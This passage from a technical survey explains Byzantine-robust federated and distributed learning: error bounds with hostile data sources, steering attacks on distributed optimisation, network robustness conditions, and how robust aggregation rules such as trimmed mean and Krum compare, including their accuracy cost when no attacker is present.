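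Ng and colleagues also allow participants to hold different amounts of normal data. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable error then depends only on the most informative group of similar participants. For example, suppose 100,000 phones hold ten examples each, 50 hospitals hold 1,000 each, and 10% of each group is hostile. Without the privacy noise, the rate above gives an error of about 0.033 for the phones and about 0.008 for the hospitals, although the hospitals hold only a twentieth as much data. A learner therefore does better to ignore the phones, whereas an average weighted by number of examples would give them most of the influence.

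### Keeping each source's data together

The bias can shrink only because the learner knows which collaborator supplied each example. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) compares this setting with the classic problem of a single corrupted dataset. It cites an older result that if an adversary can alter a share α of the examples in one dataset, no algorithm can get its error rate below 2α with a probability above one half. At α = 0.1 that limit is 20%, even if a perfect classifier exists and however large the dataset is.

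Corruption of a fixed share of the sources is different. Suppose ten participants each have 1,000 labelled emails, and one participant is hostile. One ninth of honest email consists of newsletters, so the nine honest participants have about 1,000 newsletters between them, all marked as legitimate. The hostile participant submits 1,000 newsletters marked as spam. If the server merges all the data, roughly equal numbers of newsletters carry each label, and the server can't determine which label is right. More data in the same proportions wouldn't break the tie. But if the server keeps the sources separate, it can detect that nine participants mark newsletters as legitimate and only one marks them as spam.

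Konstantinov and colleagues proved that merging fails in this way for practically any kind of classifier. For any number of examples, some distribution and some adversary create a more than 1 in 20 chance that the error rate exceeds α/(8(1 − α)), which is about 1.4% at α = 0.1.

Their alternative compares the sources in pairs. It defines the distance between two datasets as the largest difference in average loss that any model has between them. It keeps each source that lies within a set threshold of at least half the others, then trains on all the kept sources together. Honest datasets lie close to one another because they come from the same distribution, and their distances shrink roughly as 1/√m. If fewer than half the sources are hostile, any kept source must be near at least one honest source. A hostile source can pass this test only if its data do little harm.

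The resulting error is again of order 1/√(km) + α/√m, where k is the number of honest sources. The learner doesn't need to know α, and the method doesn't worsen the rate if every source is honest. If the adversary can look at all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the bound is looser, with the fourth root of α in place of α. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this is a weakness of their proof. They don't consider how much computation the method needs, and finding the largest difference in loss over every possible model is not practical for a large neural network.

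Each source must have enough examples. Suppose one kind of email is so rare that only a share α of the honest participants has received any. As many hostile participants can submit it with the opposite label, and the learner again faces a tie, this time between sources. With m examples per source, an email that rare has a frequency of about α/m, so adding participants cannot remove an error of that order. Konstantinov and colleagues proved a lower bound of α/(8m) along these lines. It is well below their upper bound of α/√m, so exactly how much error hostile participants can force on general classifiers is still unknown.

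### Counting the examples saved

Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, measured the benefit of pooling by the number of examples a group needs. The participants may receive different kinds of inputs, but one true rule labels all of them, and every honest participant should end up with an accurate classifier for its own inputs. If n participants learn separately, they need about n times as many examples as one learner. Honest participants who cooperate need only about ln n times as many. With a hostile share α the factor becomes

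αn + ln n,

up to constants, provided that n is not much larger than the complexity of the class of classifiers. For 100 participants of whom ten are hostile this is about 15, compared with 100 for separate learning and 5 for an entirely honest group.

The algorithm looks for a classifier that fits the examples of at least 90% of the participants, and tests it on everyone. Those for whom it works take it and leave. The rest repeat the procedure until hostile participants might make up more than 10% of those remaining. At that point, each remaining participant learns alone. The αn term is unavoidable because a hostile participant can invent labels for unusual inputs and pass as an honest one. The learner has to treat every such participant as possibly honest and collect a full set of examples for it.

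Giving everyone the same classifier is impossible here, even with only one hostile participant. If only two participants receive newsletters and they label them differently, the other participants' data can't show which one is lying. Separate classifiers avoid the problem because the honest participant gets a classifier that fits its own labels, and the liar's classifier doesn't matter.

Qiao's algorithm has to search through subsets of participants, which takes exponential time. He conjectured that every fast algorithm loses nearly all of the savings once the number of hostile participants grows as some power of n. His evidence is that finding a large group with compatible labels includes the problem of finding a large set of points in a network that are all connected to each other, which is known to be very hard. If he is right, the data contain enough information to benefit from untrusted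 collaborators, but extracting it may take more computation than is practical.

### When most participants are hostile

The error rates above for pooled training assume an honest majority. Qiao's guarantee holds without one, but only because the participants then learn on their own and save nothing by collaborating. In an open training run, one party may register under many names, so an honest majority can't be assumed. Once half the participants are hostile, no rule can pick the right answer from the reports alone, as in the earlier example of readings around 20 and 1,020 degrees.

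*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) therefore lets the learner return several answers. If the honest share is h = 1 − α and the vectors have variance at most σ² in every direction, the learner returns on the order of 1/h candidate means, at least one of which is within about σ·√(log(2/h)/h) of the truth. The list can be this short because a plausible candidate needs support from roughly a share h of the vectors, and only about 1/h separate groups of that size can exist. Hostile vectors must either lie close to an honest group, where they do limited harm, or form groups of their own.

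A small amount of trusted data can then pick the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted examples needed to grow only as the logarithm of the length of the list. An honest participant can always use its own data for this. Suppose three of ten participants are honest and have thermometers that read about 20 degrees, while three others report 50 and four report 100. An honest participant whose thermometer reads 20.8 can easily choose the first group, whose average has a typical error of 0.58 degrees, compared with 1 degree for a single honest reading. The choice is less reliable if the dishonest participants report 22, because a single honest reading is closer to 22 than to 20 about one time in six.

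Making the best candidate more accurate requires a much longer list. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that for normal data with unit variance, an error of δ requires a list whose length is of order

exp(log²(1/h)/δ²),

with a constant in the exponent. The length doesn't depend on the dimension. Setting the constant to 1, an honest share of 25% and a target of one standard deviation give a list of about seven. A target of 0.1 gives about 10⁸³ candidates. Choosing among them would take around 19,000 trusted examples, while averaging trusted examples alone would take about 100 per dimension. The untrusted majority could thus save trusted data in any model with more than about 200 parameters, but no computer could work through such a list.

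*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) studies regression on data grouped by source into small batches, most of which may be hostile. It seeks fast algorithms that work with smaller batches, because most sources cannot supply many examples.

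## Why an optimiser that respects every objective can be steered

The error bounds in the previous section apply when honest participants draw their examples from the same source. Often they don't, and each participant has its own idea of what a good model is. Researchers in distributed optimisation describe this with private objectives. Participant i has a function hᵢ(x) that measures how badly the model x suits it, such as the average loss on its own data, and the group looks for the x that minimises the sum

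h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x).

Most of the theory assumes convex objectives, which never curve downwards, so their sum is smallest where the participants' slopes add up to zero. In the thermometer example, a participant whose reading is a can use the convex objective (x − a)², and the sum of these objectives is smallest at the average of the readings.

### Steering the group without breaking a rule

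Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) proved in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* that if an algorithm always finds the exact minimiser when nobody is hostile, a single hostile participant can make everyone converge to any value it chooses, and nobody can detect it.

The proof constructs an attack in which the attacker picks a target t and adds up the slopes of the honest objectives at t. It invents a convex objective whose slope at t is the negative of that total. The slopes now cancel at t, so t minimises the sum of the objectives. The attacker then follows the protocol as if the invented objective were its own. An honest participant could have had that objective and would have sent the same messages. The algorithm must return the exact minimiser when every participant is honest, so it must return t here too.

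For example, suppose four honest participants have objectives (x − a)² with a = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The sum of their objectives is smallest at x = 2.5, but an attacker joins as a fifth participant and wants the answer to be 10. At x = 10 the honest slopes, 2(10 − a), are 18, 16, 14 and 12, which add up to 60. The attacker needs a slope of −60 to cancel them, so it solves 2(10 − a) = −60 and claims a = 40. The sum of all five objectives is then smallest at the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, which is 10.

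The attacker in this model knows everyone's private objective, but a rough guess would still get it close to its target. If it thinks the honest values add up to 12 when they actually add up to 10, it claims 38 and the group settles on 9.6.

This theorem covers any algorithm that is exact for honest groups, however it combines the messages. Blanchard and colleagues' lemma covered only linear aggregation rules, and its attacker might have to send a vector that no honest participant would. A cruder attack works on peer-to-peer averaging when participants take ever smaller gradient steps on their own objectives. The attacker keeps reporting the same number. As the steps shrink, the honest participants' objectives matter less and less, and the averaging draws everyone to the attacker's number. The false objective leaves nothing to detect, but Sundaram and Gharesifard think it plausible that some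 mechanism could detect this cruder attack.

The theorem does not rule out algorithms that only come close to the optimum. In the example, the right answer is 2.5 if the fifth participant is lying and 10 if it really holds 40. The messages are the same in both cases, so any deterministic algorithm gives the same answer in both, and its two errors add up to at least 7.5. An exact optimiser answers 10 and is off by 7.5 if the participant is lying, while an algorithm that ignores the participant answers 2.5 and is off by 7.5 if the participant is honest. Other algorithms can divide the error between the two cases.

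### Restricting what anyone may claim

The theorem assumes only that the objectives are convex with bounded slopes. The slope of (x − a)² has no bound, but Sundaram and Gharesifard point out that one can cap it far from a without moving the minimisers. In the example, the cap must be at least 60 for the attack to work.

If everyone knows that no honest objective has a slope steeper than 20, the attacker can't claim a steeper one without being detected. The honest slopes add up to 8x − 20, so an attacker with a slope of −20 can move the balance point only to x = 5. With a limit of 2, it can move it no further than 3. This limit is Huber's cap on the pull of each reading. The theorem's "any value" therefore depends on slopes having no common limit. An algorithm can be exact for every permitted set of objectives and still be hard to steer if the permitted objectives are restricted enough.

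Limiting where the minimisers can lie also helps. If the group knows that every true reading is between 0 and 5, a liar can claim at most 5, and the average rises only from 2.5 to 3. Sundaram and Gharesifard mention the extreme case in which all possible objectives have the same minimiser. Everyone can then find the answer alone, so any number of hostile participants is harmless, but nobody needs collaborators either.

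These restrictions are harmless only if honest objectives satisfy them. If an honest fifth participant has the objective (x − 40)² and the group limits its slope to 2, the group settles on x = 3 instead of x = 10.

### Filtering out extreme neighbours

Sundaram and Gharesifard's local filtering algorithm is not guaranteed to find the exact optimum. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) calls this kind of trade-off a "loss in optimality".

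The algorithm runs without a server. Each participant holds an estimate and knows F, the largest number of its neighbours that may be hostile. In every round, it collects its neighbours' estimates and discards the F highest above its own and the F lowest below its own. If there are fewer than F on either side, it discards all the estimates on that side. It then averages the rest with its own estimate and takes a small step down the slope of its own objective.

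A hostile estimate can pass this filter only if it lies between two honest ones. If it passes and is higher than the participant's own estimate, then F other neighbours reported values at least as high. At most F − 1 of them can be hostile, so at least one is honest. Averaging therefore can't move an honest participant outside the range of the honest estimates. If that whole range lies above the highest honest minimiser, every honest slope pushes it down, and the reverse happens if it lies below the lowest one. With suitably shrinking steps and a well enough connected network, all honest participants end up between the lowest and highest honest minimisers, which in the example are 1 and 4, whatever the attacker does.

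They may never settle on one point in that range. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe five fully connected participants, three with the objective x², one with (x − 9)² and one hostile. The hostile participant first copies the three, who discard the fourth participant's estimate as too high, and everyone drifts towards 0. It then reports a value above the fourth participant's. The others now discard the hostile value and use the fourth participant's estimate, so everyone drifts up again. By switching back and forth, the hostile participant keeps the group oscillating forever.

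Any algorithm that guarantees a result within the range of the honest participants' minimisers must sometimes ignore honest participants. Suppose nine of ten participants have the objective x² and the tenth reports (x − 10)². If the tenth is lying, every honest minimiser is 0, so the algorithm must return 0. If the tenth is honest, the algorithm receives the same messages and still returns 0, although the average of all ten objectives is minimised at 1.

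### Why honest objectives cannot all count equally

Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, measured the loss by how much weight each honest objective keeps. They sought an answer that minimises a weighted sum of the honest objectives, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Ideally all the weights would be equal, but no algorithm that tolerates even one hostile participant can guarantee this.

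The proof uses four participants, whose objectives are (x + 1)², x², x² and (x − 1)². If the last participant is hostile, the honest minimisers are −1, 0 and 0, so the answer must lie between −1 and 0. If the first is hostile, it must lie between 0 and 1. The two in the middle can't tell these cases apart, so they have to answer 0. Weighting the honest objectives equally would require −1/3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

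Suppose that f of n participants are hostile, and that an algorithm is set to withstand f̂ hostile participants, where f̂ may be larger than f. Su and Vaidya proved that no algorithm can guarantee a nonzero weight to more than n − f − f̂ of the n − f honest participants. When n > 3f̂, an algorithm can guarantee that many honest participants a weight of at least 1/(2(n − f − f̂)) each.

In one of their algorithms, every participant broadcasts its full objective. The participants then look for the x at which the slopes add up to zero after they drop the f̂ largest positive and the f̂ most negative slopes. With f̂ = 1 and the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, the slopes at x = 3 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −74. Without the 4 and the −74, the rest cancel, so the answer is 3. The dropped 4 belongs to the honest participant with the value 1, whose slope is discarded because the rule has to guard against lies in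 both directions. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization*, obtained the same guarantee with an iterative algorithm in which each participant sends only one message per round.

The table shows how each method divides the error in this example. The right answer is 2.5 if the fifth participant is lying and 10 if it is honest.

| Method | Answer | Error if the fifth is lying | Error if the fifth is honest |
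|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimiser | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slopes limited to 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Slopes limited to 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Largest and smallest slopes dropped | 3 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Fifth participant ignored | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

### Exact answers through redundancy

The total error is smaller if honest participants' objectives overlap so much that losing a few of them changes nothing. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019) gave a sufficient condition for all honest objectives to keep equal weight, but described how closely they must be related as an open problem. Gupta and Vaidya found the exact condition in 2020. As *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) explains, a group can recover the honest minimiser exactly if and only if any n − 2f̂ honest objectives have the same minimiser as all the honest ones together, a property called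 2f-redundancy.

The number is n − 2f̂ because the learner can't wait for more than n − f̂ participants to agree, since the others may be hostile, and up to f̂ of those who agree may be hostile too. Redundancy is enough because the learner can search for a group of n − f̂ participants in which every subgroup of n − 2f̂ has the same minimiser. The honest participants form such a group, so at least one exists. Any group that passes contains at least n − 2f̂ honest participants, and their minimiser is the right one.

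Suppose four participants want to locate a point on a map, and one may be hostile. The first knows that x = 3, the second that y = 1, and the third that x + y = 4. None of them can find the point alone, but any two of these three can work out that it is (3, 1). The fourth falsely claims that x − y = 10. Combined with the first claim, this gives (3, −7), and combined with the second, it gives (11, 1). The first three are the only group of three in which every pair gives the same point, so the learner finds the exact point. The honest participants gain a lot from one another here, and the learner loses no accuracy by resisting the false claim.

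Honest participants with different data can therefore have redundant objectives. Su and Vaidya (2015), in the second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, had already used a related kind of redundancy, in which each participant's objective is a mixture of a few shared functions. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that 2f-redundancy holds trivially when all participants have the same data distribution. That is true of the expected loss over the whole distribution, but participants with finite samples still get slightly different minimisers, as in the thermometer example.

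*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* therefore proposes the weaker goal of finding an answer within a distance ε of the honest minimiser. The matching condition is that dropping up to f̂ honest objectives moves the minimiser by at most ε. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* treats this condition as the counterpart of exact redundancy. The search above still works if the learner accepts differences of up to ε between a group and its subgroups. The chosen group's answer lies within ε of its honest members' answer, which lies within ε of the honest minimiser, so the total error is at most 2ε.

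For the honest values 1, 2, 3 and 4, leaving out one value moves the average from 2.5 to 2 or 3 at worst, so ε = 0.5. The most effective lie is now much smaller than 40. If the fifth participant claims 5, the groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5} look equally consistent, and a learner that picks the second outputs 3.5, which is off by exactly 2ε. ε depends on how much honest participants differ, and those differences also set a minimum error in training.

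### How the network limits resistance

In a peer-to-peer network, the position of hostile participants matters as well as their number. Local filtering assumes that attackers are F-local, meaning that no honest participant has more than F hostile neighbours, though the network may contain many more. It also needs enough links for information to get past the filters. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of participants, at least one has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that local filtering brings the honest participants into agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. This leaves enough links for honest participants to keep influencing one another, even though each may discard up to 2F neighbours.

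Participants can have many links and still fail to agree. Imagine a network with two groups of 50, where each participant is linked to everyone in their own group and one person in the other. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, then with F = 1 each participant discards the value from their only outside contact as extreme, so the two groups never agree, even if nobody is hostile. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* uses an example of this kind to show that ordinary connectivity is the wrong measure for such filters. The filters need a stronger condition because they follow a simple local rule, whereas participants who know the whole network and can do heavy computation need less connectivity.

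A sparse network can also make filtering ignore more honest participants. Suppose 75 participants form a fully connected core, and 25 outsiders each have links to three core members, with no core member linked to more than one outsider. All the outsiders could be hostile without giving any core member more than one hostile neighbour. An algorithm that guarantees an answer in the honest range with F = 1 must therefore be prepared to ignore all 25. If everyone is honest but the core's minimiser is 0 and the outsiders' is 100, the algorithm answers 0 instead of the average, 25. In a fully connected network it would have to ignore only one participant. Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that finding the largest set that attackers could occupy in this way is NP-hard, so a learner generally can't compute how large that set is in its own network.

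### Models with many parameters

With a single parameter, the minimiser of the sum always lies between the participants' own minimisers. With several parameters it may not. Take the objectives

10(x − y)² + (x + y)² and 10(x + y − 1)² + (x − y − 1)².

The two honest participants' losses are minimised at (0, 0) and (1, 0), but the first mainly penalises deviation from x = y and the second mainly penalises deviation from x + y = 1. The sum of the losses is smallest at about (0.5, 0.41), well off the line between the two minimisers. In this case, staying between the honest minimisers does not guarantee staying near the minimiser of the sum.

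In *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries*, Kuwaranancharoen, Xin and Sundaram (2024) give each participant a second estimate as a reference point. The participant computes it by filtering its neighbours' reference points on each coordinate. It then discards up to F models that are far from its reference point, followed by those with extreme values in any coordinate, and averages the rest before taking its gradient step. The honest participants converge to a bounded region that contains the true minimiser. For an earlier version of this method, *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* gives the condition that the network be ((2d + 1)F + 1)-robust, where d is the number of parameters. Even a fully connected network of n participants is only about n/2-robust, so a model with a million parameters would need about four million participants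 for each to tolerate one hostile neighbour. Kuwaranancharoen and colleagues also offer a version without the coordinate filter, which needs far fewer links but no longer guarantees that the honest participants agree.

This dependence on dimension comes partly from the goal. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) requires only that a round of averaging bring the honest participants' models closer, in average squared distance, to their original mean. With this goal, the limit on hostile participants doesn't depend on d. It depends on b, the largest number of hostile neighbours that any honest participant has (if all links have equal weight), and on μ, the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network. μ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the links, and it is small when few links connect two halves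 of the network.

Gaucher and colleagues proved that if 2b ≥ μ, no algorithm can guarantee such progress on every network with those values of μ and b. In a fully connected network, μ equals the number of honest participants, so fewer than a third of all participants may be hostile. With a server, the limit is a half. The limit is lower without a server because a hostile participant can tell different neighbours different things. For the two groups of 50 above, μ is only 2, so b = 1 reaches the limit even though every participant has 50 honest neighbours. Some networks beyond the limit may still be safe, but we can't show this from μ and b alone.

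In the practical rule from Gaucher and colleagues, each participant looks at the differences between its neighbours' models and its own. It shortens the longest differences to the length of the 2b-th longest, then moves a little in the direction of the sum of all the differences. This works if 4b < μ, which allows just under a fifth of participants to be hostile in a fully connected network. An earlier method was guaranteed to work only up to a hostile share of 1/(9√h) with h honest participants, or about 1% when h is 100. They also designed an attack that pushes the two least-connected parts of the network in opposite directions. In a test on handwritten digits, this attack disrupted three earlier methods more than other attacks did, while the new rule held up well.

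When 4b < μ, one round always reduces the average squared error, but further rounds can increase it again. Further rounds bring the honest participants closer together, but the bias from the hostile ones builds up. In a poorly connected network, the value the honest participants agree on may be further from the honest mean than their models were at the start. Gaucher and colleagues have a version of the rule that can tolerate hostile shares up to a third if it is given the identities of the hostile participants. Whether a rule without that information can do the same is an open question.

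## Robust aggregation rules and their cost when nobody attacks

Most robust aggregation rules require the server to choose f̂, the number of hostile participants to tolerate, without knowing the actual number f, which may be zero.

### How the rules limit a minority

Suppose the nine honest thermometers read 18.6, 19.1, 19.4, 19.8, 20.2, 20.5, 20.6, 21.1 and 21.6 degrees, an average of 20.1. The tenth participant is lying, and the server sets f̂ = 1.

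The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. If the liar reports 819.1 degrees, the rule drops that report and the honest report of 18.6, and the average is 20.29. The coordinate-wise median is 20.35 here, halfway between the middle two values. The geometric median treats each update as a whole and picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median.

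Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which returns the single update with the lowest score. An update's score is its average squared distance to the n − f̂ nearest updates, counting itself. When the liar reports 819.1, the nine updates nearest to any honest reading are the honest ones. The honest reading closest to their average therefore has the lowest score, and Krum returns 20.2. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = n − f̂ = 9, it discards only the 819.1 and returns the honest average, 20.1.

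Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from a reference point, such as the previous round's result. It takes the difference between each update and the reference, shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to length τ, and adds the average difference to the reference. With a reference of 20 and τ = 3, a report of 819.1 counts as 23, and the result is 20.39.

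*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) added nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that can precede any of these rules. It replaces each update with the average of its n − f̂ nearest updates, again counting itself. In the example, all nine honest readings become 20.1 and the false one becomes about 109. A trimmed mean of the mixed values is then exactly 20.1.

A liar who knows these rules would report something less conspicuous, such as 21.9 degrees.

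| Rule (f̂ = 1) | Result if the liar reports 819.1 | Result if the liar reports 21.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 100.00 | 20.28 |
| Trimmed mean | 20.29 | 20.29 |
| Median | 20.35 | 20.35 |
| Krum | 20.20 | 20.50 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 9 | 20.10 | 20.47 |
| Clipping around 20, τ = 3 | 20.39 | 20.28 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 20.10 | 20.28 |

All the robust rules stop the crude lie, but none does better than the plain mean against the subtle one. Multi-Krum drops from the best result to nearly the worst because it keeps the lie, 21.9, and discards an honest reading, 18.6, which is on average slightly farther from the other readings.

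### A common measure of robustness

Researchers now usually compare such rules by a definition from *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f participants,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the group's average and the sum runs over its members. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average. The right side is κ times the group's variance. The inequality has to hold for every group of n − f because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one.

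The robustness coefficient κ limits a rule's squared error to κ times the variance of the honest updates. An honest update picked at random has an expected squared distance from the honest average equal to that variance. Knowing only that κ = 1 therefore guarantees the server no better accuracy than if it could pick one honest participant at random and use that update alone.

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Suppose f participants send the number 1 and the rest send 0. The n − f zeros might be the honest group, and they have no spread, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest group might also consist of all f ones and n − 2f of the zeros, with average f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². An answer of 0 then has a squared error of f²/(n − f)², which is f/(n − 2f) times the variance.

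*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the proven coefficients for the main rules when f̂ = f. The last two columns give the values for 100 participants.

| Rule | Proved coefficient | f = 1 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Median, geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 4.1 | 5.1 |
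| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Krum after mixing | 56f/(n − 2f) | 0.57 | 7.0 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The trimmed mean's coefficient is within a constant factor of the lower limit as long as the hostile share stays a fixed margin below one half. The coefficients of the median, the geometric median and Krum are not, since they stay around 4 to 6 even when hostile participants are very rare. Mixing brings all three within a constant factor of the limit, Krum at every hostile share below one half and the other two under the same condition as the trimmed mean. But the constants are large enough that, with ten hostile participants out of 100, the guarantee for Krum is slightly worse after mixing than without it.

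### A guarantee for Multi-Krum

Engineers generally prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it trains faster and resists attacks better in experiments. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They also pointed out that the usual definition doesn't give each rule a single coefficient, because a rule that satisfies the inequality for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ. They therefore define κ* as the smallest such value, which equals the worst ratio of squared error to honest variance over all possible inputs. By this standard, several coefficients that researchers had considered tight are only upper bounds.

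For 100 participants with f = 10, the formulas bound κ* between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case, but only Multi-Krum's κ* could be below 1. Averaging only a few updates doesn't improve the guarantee. When hostile participants are rare, the upper bound starts to fall only once m exceeds about 17% of n.

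Multi-Krum's coefficient is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when fewer than a third of the participants are hostile, which is four times the lower bound for any rule. In the example that proves this, f honest participants send −1, the other honest participants send 0, and the hostile ones send slightly less than 1. The hostile updates are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum keeps them and drops the −1s. The honest average is −f/(n − f), but Multi-Krum returns almost +f/(n − f). The report of 21.9 degrees worked the same way. A trimmed mean would drop both ends and return 0, which halves the error.

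It is not known whether Multi-Krum reaches the best possible order. When f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain mean, whose coefficient without attackers is zero, but the upper bound formula gives 1. The formula must be loose, then, when there are few hostile participants. Bareilles and colleagues also leave open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median.

### Preparing for attackers who do not come

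A robust rule discards or shrinks updates that look unusual, even when everyone is honest. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved that a rule's worst-case error with no attackers rises with the number of attackers it can tolerate. This resembles Anscombe's insurance premium, except that the bound covers any set of honest updates, not just readings with normally distributed errors.

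The proof again uses updates that the server can interpret in two ways. Suppose nine thermometers read 20 degrees and one reads 21. A rule with f̂ = 1 must allow for the possibility that the tenth participant is lying, in which case the honest readings agree perfectly, so it has to return 20. If all ten are honest, the right average is 20.1. The squared error is 0.01 and the variance of the ten readings is 0.09, which gives a coefficient of 1/9. In general, if f̂ participants send one value and n − f̂ send another, the coefficient without attackers is at least

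f̂/(n − f̂).

Chen and colleagues extended this to any actual number of hostile participants f up to f̂. The lower limit is then

f̂/(n − f − f̂),

and Krum after mixing stays within a factor of 84 of it. (A remark in the paper gives the denominator for f = 0 as n − 2f̂, but the formula and the paper's own table both give n − f̂.) For 20 participants the limits are as follows.

| Tolerated number f̂ | Limit on κ if nobody is hostile | Same error in standard deviations | Limit on κ if f̂ participants are hostile |
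|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 2.00 |

According to Chen and colleagues' table, the trimmed mean exactly meets the limit when nobody is hostile. The median has a coefficient of 0.82 for 20 participants, and the geometric median has a coefficient of 1. Neither of these two rules has a parameter f̂ for the number of attackers the server expects, so their worst case doesn't improve when the server expects few.

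More rounds of training don't remove the error. Let G² be a bound on how far honest gradients differ from their average, in mean squared distance. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any rule that tolerates f̂ hostile participants, there is a training problem on which the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over all rounds so far, does not settle below

f̂G²/(n − f − f̂).

The only exception is a step size for which the model never moves. The example resembles the one in the previous section, where nine participants had the objective x² and the tenth had (x − 10)². Here f̂ participants have losses with a minimum at −1, and everyone else's loss has its minimum at 0. At every step the majority's gradients are identical, so the rule has to output their shared gradient, and with a small enough step size the model ends up at 0. The minimum of the average loss lies between 0 and −1, but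 the rule discards the gradients that would move the model there. With 20 honest participants and f̂ = 5, the squared gradient of the average loss at 0 is G²/3. If all participants have the same gradients, G² and the limit are both zero.

A rule can also discard useful updates when all participants draw from the same data. Krum uses only one update per round, so it loses the noise reduction that averaging provides. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) estimates that, with no attackers, Krum may need up to n times as many steps as averaging. It proposes a rule called multi-Bulyan to bring that factor closer to n/(n − f), the slowdown expected if the server used n − f of the n updates.

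### Misjudging the number of attackers

Setting f̂ too low is much more dangerous than setting it too high. If two of ten thermometers falsely report 1,020 degrees, the other eight report 20, and f̂ = 1, the trimmed mean drops only one of the false readings and averages the other with seven correct ones, giving 145. More extreme false readings could push the result to any value. Chen and colleagues proved that, whenever f̂ is below f, some rules that satisfy the definition for f̂ have no finite coefficient for f, and that training with them can diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size. Not all rules fail this way, since the median withstands any minority.

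Setting f̂ above the actual number of hostile participants preserves the guarantee, since a rule that is robust to f̂ of them is also robust to fewer, with the same κ. But it raises the lower limit. When nobody is hostile, this limit is always below 1 because f̂ is less than half of n.

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Sixteen participants trained an image classifier called ResNet-20, and the server used a trimmed mean. In some runs nobody was hostile, and in others four participants sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 10%. Participants had very different mixes of classes in the "uneven" runs and similar mixes in the "even" runs.

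| f̂ | Nobody hostile, uneven | Nobody hostile, even | Four hostile, uneven | Four hostile, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With no attackers present, setting the server to tolerate seven lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when the data were evenly distributed across participants and by 22 points when they were not. With four attackers, a server set to tolerate only three trained a nearly useless model, while one set to tolerate seven lost between about 2 and 11 points compared with the correct setting. An operator who is unsure how many attackers to plan for (f) should therefore choose a higher f, especially if participants have similar data.

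One comparison in the table goes against the theory. With uneven data and f̂ = 4, the model did better with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%), although the worst-case limit is higher with attackers present. A likely reason is that the attackers sent random noise, which tends to be extreme, so trimming removed mostly noise when they were present and honest values when they were not. The attack was also weak, and a smarter one would probably have narrowed or reversed the gap.

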